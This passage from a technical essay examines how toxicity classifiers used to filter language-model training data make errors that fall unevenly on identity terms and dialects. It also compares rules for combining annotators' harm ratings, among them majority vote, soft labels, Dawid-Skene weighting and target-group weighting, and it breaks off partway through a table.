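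The output filter probably adds to it. The filter removes texts that its own classifier scores as toxic, so the texts that Perspective still scores high are often ones on which the two classifiers disagree. Some are toxic texts that the filter's classifier missed, and others are harmless texts that Perspective wrongly scores high.

Welbl and colleagues found that the classifier's false alarms were concentrated on identity terms rather than spread evenly over all subjects. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations, but in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. After the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations. Relative to high-scoring texts without the word, those with it had become about ten times as common, so filtering was far less effective at removing flagged text that mentioned gay people than other flagged text.

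Not all of that text was harmless. One of the researchers read 50 continuations as a rough check and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. If those shares hold for all the flagged texts containing "gay", false positives containing the word made up between 10% and 20% of everything flagged. That is a serious systematic fault, but too small to explain why most of the highest-scoring texts were false positives. The published examples include descriptions of a beer, which scored 0.90, and of truffle oil, which scored 0.87. Neither mentions an identity group, and both are very unlike the forum comments that Perspective was trained on.

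Regression to the mean therefore probably explains more of the mismatch than identity terms do, although we can't calculate each one's exact share from these data. A better test would have people rate texts generated by the same model and given the same toxicity score, half of them containing identity terms. If the two halves were equally toxic overall and the classifier had no fault specific to these terms, both would contain the same share of false alarms.

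The raters and the classifier also had slightly different tasks. Raters saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation added to its toxicity. A sentence fragment that looks hostile alone may be harmless in context, and vice versa, so part of the gap comes from this difference in tasks.

### Outputs chosen for a low score

The output filter makes the opposite error. It released a continuation that its classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of four candidates if none qualified. Yet for 31% of toxic prompts, Perspective scored at least one of the 25 released continuations above 0.5. Some of these must have been released because all four candidates were toxic, and others are texts that the classifier wrongly passed.

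A second classifier is a weak check on the first if the raters who labeled the training data for both were skewed in the same way. That is possible here because the output filter's classifier was trained on Civil Comments, a dataset associated with Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested a similar filter that kept whichever of ten GPT-2 continuations had the lowest toxicity score. Crowdworkers found the filtered output less toxic than GPT-2's unfiltered output, but the filter performed poorly because GPT-2 rarely generated a harmless continuation of a toxic prompt, so even the lowest-scoring of the ten could be toxic.

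Measuring errors at this end of the scale with human ratings is expensive because harm is rare there, so many texts must be rated. Suppose a classifier estimates that 1% of the released texts are toxic and the true figure is 2%. A sample of 300 would contain about six toxic texts instead of the predicted three, a difference that chance could easily produce. But a service that releases a hundred million answers would release a million more toxic answers than predicted.

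### The cost to minority dialects and topics

Filtering also changes what a model can write and understand. Researchers often measure this with the loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next piece of text. When trained on the most strictly filtered data, the model used by Welbl and colleagues predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

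The increase in loss was uneven. The original model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but the filtered models did worse on text about women than on text about men. Their loss also rose more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for usage associated with white Americans.

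Part of the overall increase in loss comes from having less data. The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents, but only 0.6% of the original documents scored 0.5 or higher, so by Perspective's own scores fewer than 1% of the removed documents were more likely toxic than not. Training a model on a random 22% of the documents would have shown how much of the increase came from having less data. Data size alone is less likely to explain why the loss rose more for some groups than others.

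Xu and colleagues compared dialects more directly, using tweets in African American English paired with equivalents in white-aligned English. They detoxified GPT-2 in four ways, including further training on non-toxic text and several kinds of steering, and measured perplexity, another way of expressing the loss. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Another method had adjustable strength. Perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English without steering, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting.

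Xu and colleagues removed every training comment that between 10% and 50% of annotators called toxic, so the classifiers learned mostly from comments on which annotators agreed. The bias still appeared, as one would expect when the whole annotator pool shares a skew. The study may underestimate the effect on the dialect, because they used Perspective to decide which tweets were harmless, so the test would have left out harmless dialect tweets that Perspective wrongly flagged.

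Crowdworkers confirmed that detoxification had made the models' writing worse. For 50 prompts in each dialect, they compared a continuation from GPT-2 with one from a detoxified version and chose the better one for topic, fluency and style. The detoxified versions did consistently worse with prompts in African American English. When judging which continuation stayed on topic better, crowdworkers chose the one from the adjustable-strength method only half as often for these prompts as for white-aligned prompts.

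It is less clear whether detoxified models also write more toxic text in response to African American English. For the model trained with the strictest filter, Perspective flagged at least one of several continuations for 22% of prompts in the dialect and 14% of white-aligned prompts. Welbl and colleagues' raters found 2% of continuations toxic for prompts in the dialect and 4% for white-aligned prompts, with standard errors of 3 and 4 percentage points. These ratings don't support the gap in Perspective's scores, but 100 texts per dialect are too few to rule out a real gap.

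Loss is also a poor way to detect the damage done by an output filter. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts even the texts it dislikes with probability *ε*, the loss per token of a text with *n* tokens can't rise by more than

−ln(*ε*) / *n*

If a filter blocked all but one in a hundred million of a model's texts about female actors, the model would almost never release text about them, but its loss on a 1,000-token text about them would rise by at most 0.018 per token. Loss on ordinary web text is about 2.4 per token, so the increase would be barely noticeable.

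### Where developers set the cutoff

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text filtered at five cutoffs for Perspective toxicity scores, then tested the models on questions from many subjects.

| Documents removed | Share of data kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
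| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| Score below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7 |

Stricter filters produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognizing it. The inverse filter in the last row, which removed the *least* toxic documents, gave the best results for recognizing toxicity. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the drop in question answering may be due to the smaller amount of data. The inverse filter's improvement suggests that high-scoring documents contain something useful. Books, for example, had some of the highest scores for both toxicity and quality.

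The study measured toxic writing with Perspective, the same classifier that had filtered the training data. Longpre and colleagues say that "toxic" in their results means whatever triggers the classifier. If the classifier gives harmless text about gay people too high a toxicity score, a filtered model that avoids the subject will look safer.

The same cutoff can also select very different amounts of text in different studies. Removing everything above 0.5 took out 24% of Longpre and colleagues' data, but only 0.6% of Welbl and colleagues' documents scored that high, although both used versions of the C4 web collection. Welbl and colleagues' version already excluded documents containing words on a list of obscenities. The two percentages may also count different things, and Jigsaw may have changed the classifier between the studies. A developer therefore can't assume that a cutoff copied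 from a paper will remove the same kind of text.

These models are small by current standards, and their results are mainly of historical interest, but the basic design is still in use. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), a multilingual language model, trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. This share is fixed, regardless of how common toxic text is in a language. If 1% of the documents in one language are toxic, at least 80% of those removed will be non-toxic, even if the classifier ranks every document correctly.

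*CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, uses the highest of six toxicity scores for each sample. By default it accepts samples below 0.1, rejects those above 0.5 and can send the rest to a language model for a second opinion. This saves money, but the samples with the highest scores are rejected without a second opinion, even though upward errors are most concentrated among them. Taking the highest of six scores increases these errors because it favours whichever score has the largest upward error.

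Filters for dangerous knowledge raise a similar difficulty. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to train models that know little about biological weapons, using published research on related topics as a stand-in for the dangerous material. Their first filter flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which was 8.42% of the main training data. In some versions, a classifier then scored the flagged documents. In the final phase of training, which used more scientific text, a cutoff of 0.0105 on the classifier's score removed about 5% of documents and a cutoff of 0.5 removed 2%.

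On a labelled test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, and 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. More than a third of the test set was relevant, a much higher share than on the web. If 1% of the training documents were relevant, about 88% of those removed by the list alone would be harmless. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the training data, but they looked at a few removed documents and concluded that false positives were probably common. One of these documents was about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and another was a question about protecting software from copying.

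This may be a good trade for their purpose, since accuracy on the dangerous topics fell from about 40% to 30% while average performance on general benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points. A low cutoff makes sense when missing a dangerous document is much worse than wrongly removing a harmless one. This reasoning is weaker for toxicity, where the wrongly removed text may be most of what a model would have learned about a small group of people. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also consider classifier-based filtering hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses, but still safer than relying on safeguards added after training.

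Outsiders can rarely check these choices. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones tend to describe their filters only in general terms. The paragraph on safety filtering in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the categories of content removed but gives no cutoffs.

### Which studies asked people

The most recent human check is *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026). They examined four filters for training data and three guardrails, which are classifiers that check prompts and answers while a model is in use. The table shows how researchers judged the results of selection in each study.

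| Study | Human judgment after selection? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues | Yes | Toxicity of the models' outputs, including high-scoring ones |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Toxicity and quality of outputs compared with the original model's |
| Stranisci and colleagues | Yes | Whether annotators would remove sentences that filters or guardrails had flagged |
| Longpre and colleagues | No | Perspective scores of outputs, and benchmark results |
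| Stranisci and Hardmeier | No | How often filters remove mentions of men and women |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Only an informal look at a few documents | The models' knowledge and benchmark results |

Differences in removal rates between groups are hard to interpret without human judgments. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that a word list of sexual terms removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, while Perspective removed 0.13% and 0.11%, respectively. The word list's higher rate for women could mean that it is unfair to them, or that pages that demean women mention them more often.

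Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences from the web. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by filters and 91.3% of those flagged by guardrails. The flagged sentences they would have kept include a review mentioning a Black drag queen.

These figures overstate the filters' error rate in ordinary use because the researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, and a sentence that every system flags is more likely to be harmful. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it. A student could find a sentence toxic and still want a model to learn from it, so some of the disagreement with the filters is about what should be removed rather than how accurately the classifier detects toxicity.

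The students agreed on 85% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.46, which implies that each would have removed roughly 17% of the whole sample. They would have removed only 11.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged. In this sample, the flags were therefore little or no help in finding what the students wanted to remove, though this may be partly due to how the sentences were chosen.

The study also reports large differences between groups. Among sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged, one guardrail flagged 68.3% of those mentioning transgender people and 43.6% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates show that guardrails and filters tend to flag the same text about transgender people, but not what share of all such text a guardrail would block.

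## Combining several judgments into one label

Filters and reward models usually learn from one label per item, even when several people judged it. The rule chosen for combining their judgments affects how much rater error reaches the score.

The best rule for combining judgments depends on what annotators are judging. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend resolving disagreement in objective tasks, such as counting how often a name appears in a document. For subjective tasks, such as identifying sexist language, they recommend designing the task carefully to prevent as many mistakes as possible, then keeping the disagreement that remains.

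Suppose five raters judge this comment: "The new cashier is deaf, so bring a book for the queue." They use a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very harmful), and a rating of 2 or more counts as "harmful". Ana rates it 1, Ben 0 and Carla 1. David and Emma, who are deaf, rate it 3 and 4.

| Rule | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Two of the five ratings are 2 or higher | "Not harmful" |
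| Average rating | (1 + 0 + 1 + 3 + 4) / 5 | 1.8 out of 4 |
| Soft label | 2/5 and 3/5 | 40% "harmful", 60% "not harmful" |
| Weighting by estimated accuracy | Each answer counts according to the rater's estimated error rates | 0.08% chance of "harmful" (worked out below) |
| Ratings of the targeted group | (3 + 4) / 2 | 3.5 out of 4 |

### Majority vote

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) reports that some projects require more than a simple majority, either allowing at most one dissenting label or requiring unanimity.

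Majority vote works well when a question has a right answer and raters make independent mistakes. If each of five raters has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Majority vote works much less well when raters hold different views. The table gives the chance that a majority of randomly drawn raters calls a comment harmful.

| Share of the population that finds the comment harmful | 3 raters | 5 raters | 101 raters |
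|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 2% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 98% |

If the target is the population's majority view, the correct label for a comment that 40% of people find harmful is "not harmful". A majority vote of three raters gets this wrong 35% of the time, and adding two more raters barely reduces the error. Two such comments, each judged by three raters, get opposite labels 46% of the time, even if their wording is almost identical. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) likewise warns that majority labels on subjective tasks may not be consistent with each other. With 101 raters the label is nearly always correct, but it doesn't show that 40% of people found the comment harmful.

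A classifier can recover some of this information because it averages the labels of similar comments. If it were trained on majority votes of three raters, it would give a score of about 0.35 to comments that 40% of people find harmful, close to the true share. If it were trained on majority votes of 101 raters, it would give those comments 0.02 and comments that 10% find harmful practically 0. A tiny training error could then reverse the order of the two groups. Taking the majority vote of a large panel therefore discards most of the information the extra raters provided if the score will later be used to rank comments.

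Voting can also enlarge a skew. Suppose raters have a 60% chance of objecting to harmless comments in one dialect and a 40% chance of objecting to equally harmless comments in another. The gap is 20 percentage points for a single rater, 37 points for a majority of five and 96 points for a majority of 101. If the chances are instead 20% and 5%, a majority of five reduces the gap from 15 points to under 6.

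*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on this growth, which rises with the square root of the number of raters when they all lean the same way. The paper describes majority vote in small crowds as "a bias accumulator rather than a filter". An upper limit doesn't mean that the gap always grows, however. In the paper's simulation with mostly competent raters, voting exaggerated the gap with fewer than 15 raters, but the excess disappeared as the crowd grew.

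### Averages and soft labels

An average rating takes into account how strongly each person reacted. Using four times as many raters halves the typical error from independent variation between raters, but it doesn't correct for skew in the pool they are drawn from.

The average alone doesn't show whether annotators disagreed. The cashier comment's 1.8 could also have come from four ratings of 2 and one of 1. Storing the standard deviation with the average would show the difference. It is 1.64 for the cashier comment and 0.45 for the other set of ratings. The standard errors of the averages are about 0.73 and 0.20, so anyone selecting on the score has reason to trust the cashier comment's average much less. A standard deviation from five ratings is only a rough estimate, though.

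A soft label keeps the proportion of raters who chose each answer, but not who objected or how strongly. Many datasets would also need to store the number of raters, because two out of five and 200 out of 500 both give 40%. The standard error is 22 percentage points with five raters and 2 with 500.

With the usual loss functions, training on soft labels is equivalent to training on every rater's answer separately. For comments that 40% of people find harmful, a classifier learns a score of 0.40 from soft labels and 0.35 from majority votes of three raters. The two kinds of label thus produce nearly the same scores when each item has only three raters. The advantage of soft labels grows with the number of raters per item.

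### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

Some raters are more careful than others, so it seems sensible to give their answers more weight. The difficulty is finding out who is careful when nobody knows the correct labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patient records, where they wanted to estimate errors without knowing a patient's true response. Their method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the raters' error rates:

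1. Give every item a provisional label, typically the majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as correct, and estimate how often each rater misses harmful items and how often they wrongly flag harmless ones.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each item is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Step 3 multiplies the evidence from all the raters:

odds of "harmful" = (share of harmful items / share of harmless items) × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × …

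For each rater, *r* is the probability of their answer if the item is harmful, divided by its probability if the item is harmless. If a rater answers "harmful" 90% of the time whether or not the item is harmful, *r* is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so their answers have no effect. A "harmful" answer from a strict rater counts for less than one from a lenient rater.

The method can overrule a majority. In a worked example from Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, two of three raters choose a label, but the model gives that label a probability of only 11%. Much of the effect comes from the label being rare, though Passonneau and Carpenter attribute it to the adjustment for raters' accuracy and bias. If both labels were equally common, the probability would be 34%.

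#### A consistent minority

The same calculation can treat raters with a minority view as careless. Suppose the five raters have judged 100 comments. Apart from occasional slips, they agree that 40 are harmful and 40 are harmless. The other 20 are jokes about deaf people, including the one about the cashier, and only David and Emma object to them.

The majority vote labels all 20 jokes harmless. In step 2, David's and Emma's objections therefore count as mistakes, and they appear to have wrongly flagged 20 of 60 harmless comments, or 33%. Suppose that all their other error rates, and both rates for Ana, Ben and Carla, are 5%. The odds that the cashier comment is harmful are then

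(40/60) × (0.05/0.95)³ × (0.95/0.33)² ≈ 0.0008

Although 40% of the annotators objected to the comment, the method now gives it only a 0.08% chance of being harmful. This probability is so close to zero that the next round produces almost the same error rates, and the method settles on the majority's view.

David and Emma also lose influence over comments on other subjects, which they may judge as carefully as anyone else. If Ana, Ben and Carla call one of these comments harmful and David and Emma disagree, the method gives it a 96% chance of being harmful. If Ana, David and Emma call it harmful and Ben and Carla disagree, the method gives it a 22% chance.

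*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) describes the method as "a popularity contest for labels", because it infers reliability from agreement with other raters. If most of a pool misreads a dialect, the raters who understand it will look unreliable. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that the model can't tell which answers are true when too many raters deliberately give wrong ones.

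#### Near-certainty about contested items

*Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) shows that the method can assign a very high probability to an answer after a close vote, even when it treats all raters as equally accurate. If six of ten raters choose one answer and each rater is 90% accurate, that answer gets a probability of 98.8%. The calculation is correct under its assumptions, but raters that accurate would split so closely on only about 1% of items, so a dataset full of six-to-four votes is strong evidence that the assumptions are wrong.

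Ueda and colleagues simulated 1,000 raters and compared estimated soft labels with the true ones. The simple vote share was off by 0.021 on average, and Dawid and Skene's method by 0.414, about the error from rounding every true share to 0 or 1. The researchers' own variant, which allows the true label to be a proportion, was off by 0.016, but it had an advantage because they generated the data from the same model. Harm datasets also rarely have close to 1,000 raters per item.

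#### Results on real ratings

Estimating each rater's accuracy seems to bring little benefit on real toxicity labels. Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh (2023), in *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms*, found that Dawid and Skene's method did not perform substantially better than majority vote on toxicity labels or on predictions of reoffending. They also found that some raters were accurate overall but treated comments about different groups differently, so favouring accurate raters would not remove this bias.

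Singer and colleagues compared ways of combining labels on 5,000 comments from a Jigsaw dataset, with a median of four labels per comment. Majority vote did better than a rule that weighted raters by their error rates, which were estimated from the reference labels. They suggest this happened because the raters were already reliable and many had judged too few comments for good estimates. The comparison would also favour majority vote if the reference labels came from votes by similar raters.

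Some projects go further and remove raters with low reliability scores. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested this on the DICES conversations, including the ratings that Aroyo and colleagues had removed as careless. They ranked the raters with three methods, including MACE, which builds on Dawid and Skene's model. Spam detection was most accurate when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters. When they removed more than about 5%, the average ratings moved away from those of the careful raters, because the methods often removed people who simply disagreed with other raters.

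Most careless raters were hard to distinguish from the others, and those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. The second result is partly circular, since giving every conversation the same label was one of the reasons for calling a DICES rater careless. Someone who always clicks "safe" will often agree with the majority, so a filter based on agreement may keep them. The results still show why a developer should check working time and answers to test questions before removing anyone for disagreeing.

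### Giving weight to the group a comment targets

When five people vote on a comment's label, members of the group it targets can easily be outvoted. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that these members are usually well placed to judge the comment, because it affects them most and they are likely to have relevant experience.

Their system uses one model to predict which group a comment targets and another to predict how members of that group would rate it. It leaves the votes unchanged, but can flag comments where the group's predicted opinion differs from the majority's so that a moderator can look again. For the cashier comment, it would ideally report 3.5 next to the overall average of 1.8.

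The rating model was trained on a dataset with five raters per comment. Its inputs were the text, the raters' demographic details and their survey answers about their experience online. Its average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating was 0.59 on the five-step scale, compared with 0.76 for a model given only the text. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, the system identified all the targeted groups correctly for 58% and at least one for 81%, so it would predict ratings for entirely the wrong people on about one comment in five.

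Knowing a rater's group is also a poor substitute for knowing their views. Adding only the rater's race to the text did not improve predictions of individual ratings, while adding all the demographic and survey answers reduced the error by 22%. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein warn against assuming that a group shares a single opinion, and recommend using the predictions to decide where to collect more ratings from a community.

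Ueda and colleagues weight the votes themselves. Each rater's weight is

weight = group's share of the intended population / group's share of the item's raters

If deaf and hearing people should count equally, David and Emma each get a weight of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and the other three each get 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. This raises the share of "harmful" votes from 40% to 50%. Ueda and colleagues prove that this weighted share is correct on average if the raters are representative of their groups.

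Weighting can remove skew caused by having the wrong mix of raters, but the developer still has to choose which population the raters should represent. If the target is the average view on a platform where 1% of users are deaf, the same formula gives 1%, but it gives 100% if only deaf people's opinions count.

Weighting also adds independent error, because a few people determine much of the result. If one of five raters belongs to the targeted group and gets half the total weight, the variance due to individual differences is 56% higher than in an unweighted average. A single wrong click by that rater can move the result by up to half the scale.

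Singer and colleagues offer a correction that doesn't require raters from the targeted group. It adjusts the cutoffs until comments that mention a protected group are labeled "toxic" about as often as other comments. This can offset a tendency to label harmless comments about the group as toxic, but it will create errors if comments that mention the group really are abusive more often.

### Selecting from the combined labels

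Selecting comments by their combined label shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose five randomly drawn raters, instead of three, judge each comment in the earlier set: 9,000 mild comments (10% of people object), 900 contested ones (50%) and 100 clearly harmful ones (90%). A platform wants to hide 100 of them.

Majority vote labels about 626 comments harmful and gives no way to rank them. If the platform hides 100 of these at random, an average of 51% of people would object to each one. If the platform kept the vote shares from the same ratings, it could hide the 87 or so unanimous comments first, then fill the remaining places with comments that four of five raters called harmful. The average would then be 74%, compared with 90% for a perfect selection.

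The vote shares still overstate the harm, but the number of votes makes it possible to correct them. Dawid and Skene's method, which allows only two kinds of comment, would most likely separate the mild ones from all the rest:

| "Harmful" votes | Vote share | Approximate Dawid-Skene probability | True average share who object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 80% | 43% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 98% | 56% |
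| 5 of 5 | 100% | over 99% | 77% |

The third column, unlike the fourth, indicates whether the comment belongs to the more harmful of two classes. Reading it as a measure of how many people object leads to large errors, especially for contested comments.

The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Independent error | Pool skew | Information for discounting contested items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Falls very slowly on contested items | Can shrink or grow | Lost |
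| Average rating | Falls steadily with more raters | Unchanged | Kept if the spread is stored too |
| Soft label | Falls steadily with more raters | Unchanged | Kept if the number of raters is stored too |
| Dawid and Skene's method | Falls most when some raters are careless | Tends to confirm the pool's main view | Mostly lost |
| Target-group weighting | Often rises because few people carry much of the weight | Can fall if the group's raters are representative | Kept if the unweighted ratings are stored too |

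### Three ways of training on HateXplain

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared ways of handling disagreement in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts.

The researchers trained three classifiers based on BERT, an early language model. One learned from majority labels and another from soft labels. The third, a per-rater model, had a separate output for each of 106 raters who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and it averaged these outputs to make a prediction.

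| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-rater model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed "offensive" posts | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on the hate/offensive boundary | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training recovers what the majority vote discarded, and that the problem has to be fixed when people design the labelling task. But they measured accuracy against the majority vote of the same three raters, so part of the accuracy gap comes from how they measured it.

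Suppose 60% of possible raters would call each post in a set offensive and 40% would call it hate speech. A perfect model of the majority view would label every post "offensive". If three raters label each post, their majority label will be "offensive" on 60% of the posts where they split two to one and on 77% of the posts where they all agree. The model would therefore appear 17 points less accurate on the disputed posts, although all the posts are equally divisive. An accuracy of 58% on disputed posts could be close to the maximum if opinion on them is that evenly divided. If most disputes came from one rater's mistake on a clear post, a good model should do much better.

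The similar results for majority and soft labels are also unsurprising, because with three raters both methods train a model to give similar scores, and accuracy depends only on which label scores highest. A model trained on soft labels could better estimate how many people object without being more accurate on this test.

Averaging may instead explain the per-rater model's poor result on "offensive" posts. "Offensive" is the middle category, so if some raters' outputs lean towards hate speech and others towards normal, the average may rarely favour it. Some outputs were also trained on as few as 50 posts. Muhumuza and colleagues note that averaging can obscure minority views the model has learned. They did not test jury learning, which lets a developer choose whose predicted votes count.

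Other studies had more success with similar models. *Dealing with Disagreements* reports that predicting each rater's labels matched or beat its baseline models on seven subjective tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped raters who tended to agree and trained on each group's labels, which worked better than majority vote or separate models for every rater. Grouping gives each viewpoint more training data, which the HateXplain model may have lacked.

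The fall in confidence from 0.71 to 0.50 is more promising, because a moderator could use low confidence to find contested posts. But averaging outputs that disagree lowers confidence automatically. The comparison covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether the per-rater model was more confident when it was right. If its confidence fell equally on all posts, the drop wouldn't help find errors.

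Muhumuza and colleagues also tested whether disputes about hate speech and offensiveness came from careless reading. HateXplain's raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. The researchers measured the overlap between each pair of raters by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had highlighted. If each rater highlights four words and they share three, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

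Among pairs of raters who chose different labels, 58.2% had an overlap of at least 0.5 in the words they highlighted, and some highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who disagreed on the label and 0.57 for pairs who agreed, a difference that was not statistically significant. If carelessness had caused most of the disagreements, pairs who disagreed should have had less overlap than pairs who agreed.

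This is good evidence that most of these raters noticed the same words, but it can't rule out every kind of error. A hurried rater can still spot a slur, and a rater can highlight the right words and then click the wrong label. The raters may also have understood "hate speech" and "offensive" differently, in which case clearer instructions like those Röttger and colleagues tested might settle many of the disputes. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations with only three raters per post and no information about the raters' backgrounds.

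## Collecting more labels

A developer who wants more accurate harm scores can spend money on ratings in four ways:

- more raters per item, from the same pool;
- more items, with the same number of raters each;
- raters from a different pool;
- fresh ratings of the items that a first score has already selected.

These purchases reduce different errors, and the cheapest one to organize, more raters from the same pool, soon stops helping.

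### More raters per item

If *k* randomly drawn raters from one pool judge each item, the error variance of their average rating is

error variance = shared part + individual part / *k*

The shared error is the part of the rater pool's skew that varies with the content. The individual error comes from each rater's strictness, particular reactions and mistakes. Only the individual error shrinks as *k*, the number of labels per item, grows.

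Suppose the target judgments have a variance of 1, both parts of the error have a variance of 0.5, and everything follows a normal distribution. A platform selects the 1% of items with the highest average ratings:

| Raters per item | Average score of selected items | True average | Pool skew | Individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 3.37 | 2.11 | 1.05 | 0.21 |
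| 25 | 3.29 | 2.16 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| No limit | 3.26 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0 |

Going from one rater to five raises the true average by 0.22, and unlimited further raters would add only 0.07. With a perfect score, the true average would be 2.67. The skew among the selected items grows slightly as raters are added, because skew makes up a larger share of the remaining error.

Without any skew, more raters help for longer. In the set of 10,000 comments where three raters' unanimous verdicts picked out 194, larger panels give these results:

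| Rule | Comments selected | True average share who object |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 raters say "harmful" | 194 | 63% |
| 5 of 5 | 87 | 77% |
| 10 of 10 | 36 | 89% |
| The 194 comments with the most votes from 10 raters | 194 | 70% |

Ten unanimous raters are right far more often than three, but they select far fewer comments and miss about 65 of the 100 clearly harmful ones. The last row is a fairer comparison with three raters because the platform hides the same number of comments in both cases. There, adding seven raters per comment, or 70,000 ratings in total, raises the average from 63% to 70%, close to the 71% that a perfect selection of 194 comments would reach. The rest of the rise to 89% comes from hiding fewer comments.

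### A different rater pool

In the example with normal distributions, a single rater from a pool without skew would give an error variance of 0.5, the same as an unlimited number of raters from the skewed pool. The top 1% would therefore have the same true average, 2.18.

Every pool of raters has some skew, but splitting the ratings between two pools can reduce error if their skews differ. Suppose a second pool's skew is as large as the first's and unrelated to it. Using five raters from each pool instead of ten from one lowers the error variance from 0.55 to 0.30 and raises the true average of the top 1% from 2.14 to 2.34. If both pools misread a dialect in the same way, however, mixing them does not reduce that error.

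A second pool of raters can also reveal skew that doesn't show in the first pool's ratings. If raters in one pool agree with each other but consistently differ from another pool on one kind of comment, at least one pool is skewed on those comments. Which one depends on the target judgment.

### More items or more raters per item

With a fixed budget, every extra rater per item means fewer items. The best split depends on what the ratings are for.

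If the aim is to estimate an average over many items, such as how harmful a chatbot's answers are overall, one rating per item is best. Spreading *B* ratings over *B*/*k* items gives the average a variance of

(*k* × variance between items + individual variance) / *B*

if each rating comes from a different rater. The variance between items includes any skew that varies with content. With 1,000 ratings, a variance between items of 1.5 and an individual variance of 0.5, the standard error is 0.045 with one rater per item and 0.089 with five. A second rating of the same item mostly repeats what the first one showed, while a rating of a new item also shows how items differ.

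In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) also recommend collecting one rating each on more documents, rather than two each on half as many, when evaluating machine translation. They used ratings from three professional translators, who had marked errors in each translation by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. The researchers simulated smaller evaluations by drawing from these ratings, then checked how often a repeat evaluation would confirm every significant difference between systems.

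When two translators ranked the systems on a single document, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. Over all the documents both had rated, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.85, so individual differences largely averaged out. Riley and colleagues warn that other tasks may have different noise. Their advice to give one rater all the systems' versions of the same document should still apply to harm ratings, because a strict rater who judges two chatbots' answers to the same prompt is strict about both.

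#### Training a classifier

Training also favours more items, as Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, found with a budget of 12,000 labels. One of their four tasks was detecting offensive language. They simulated the labelling by drawing from the several labels that each text in an existing dataset already had, and averaged the scores of three models:

| How they spent the labels | Average score |
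|---|---|
| 12,000 texts, one label each | 81.5 |
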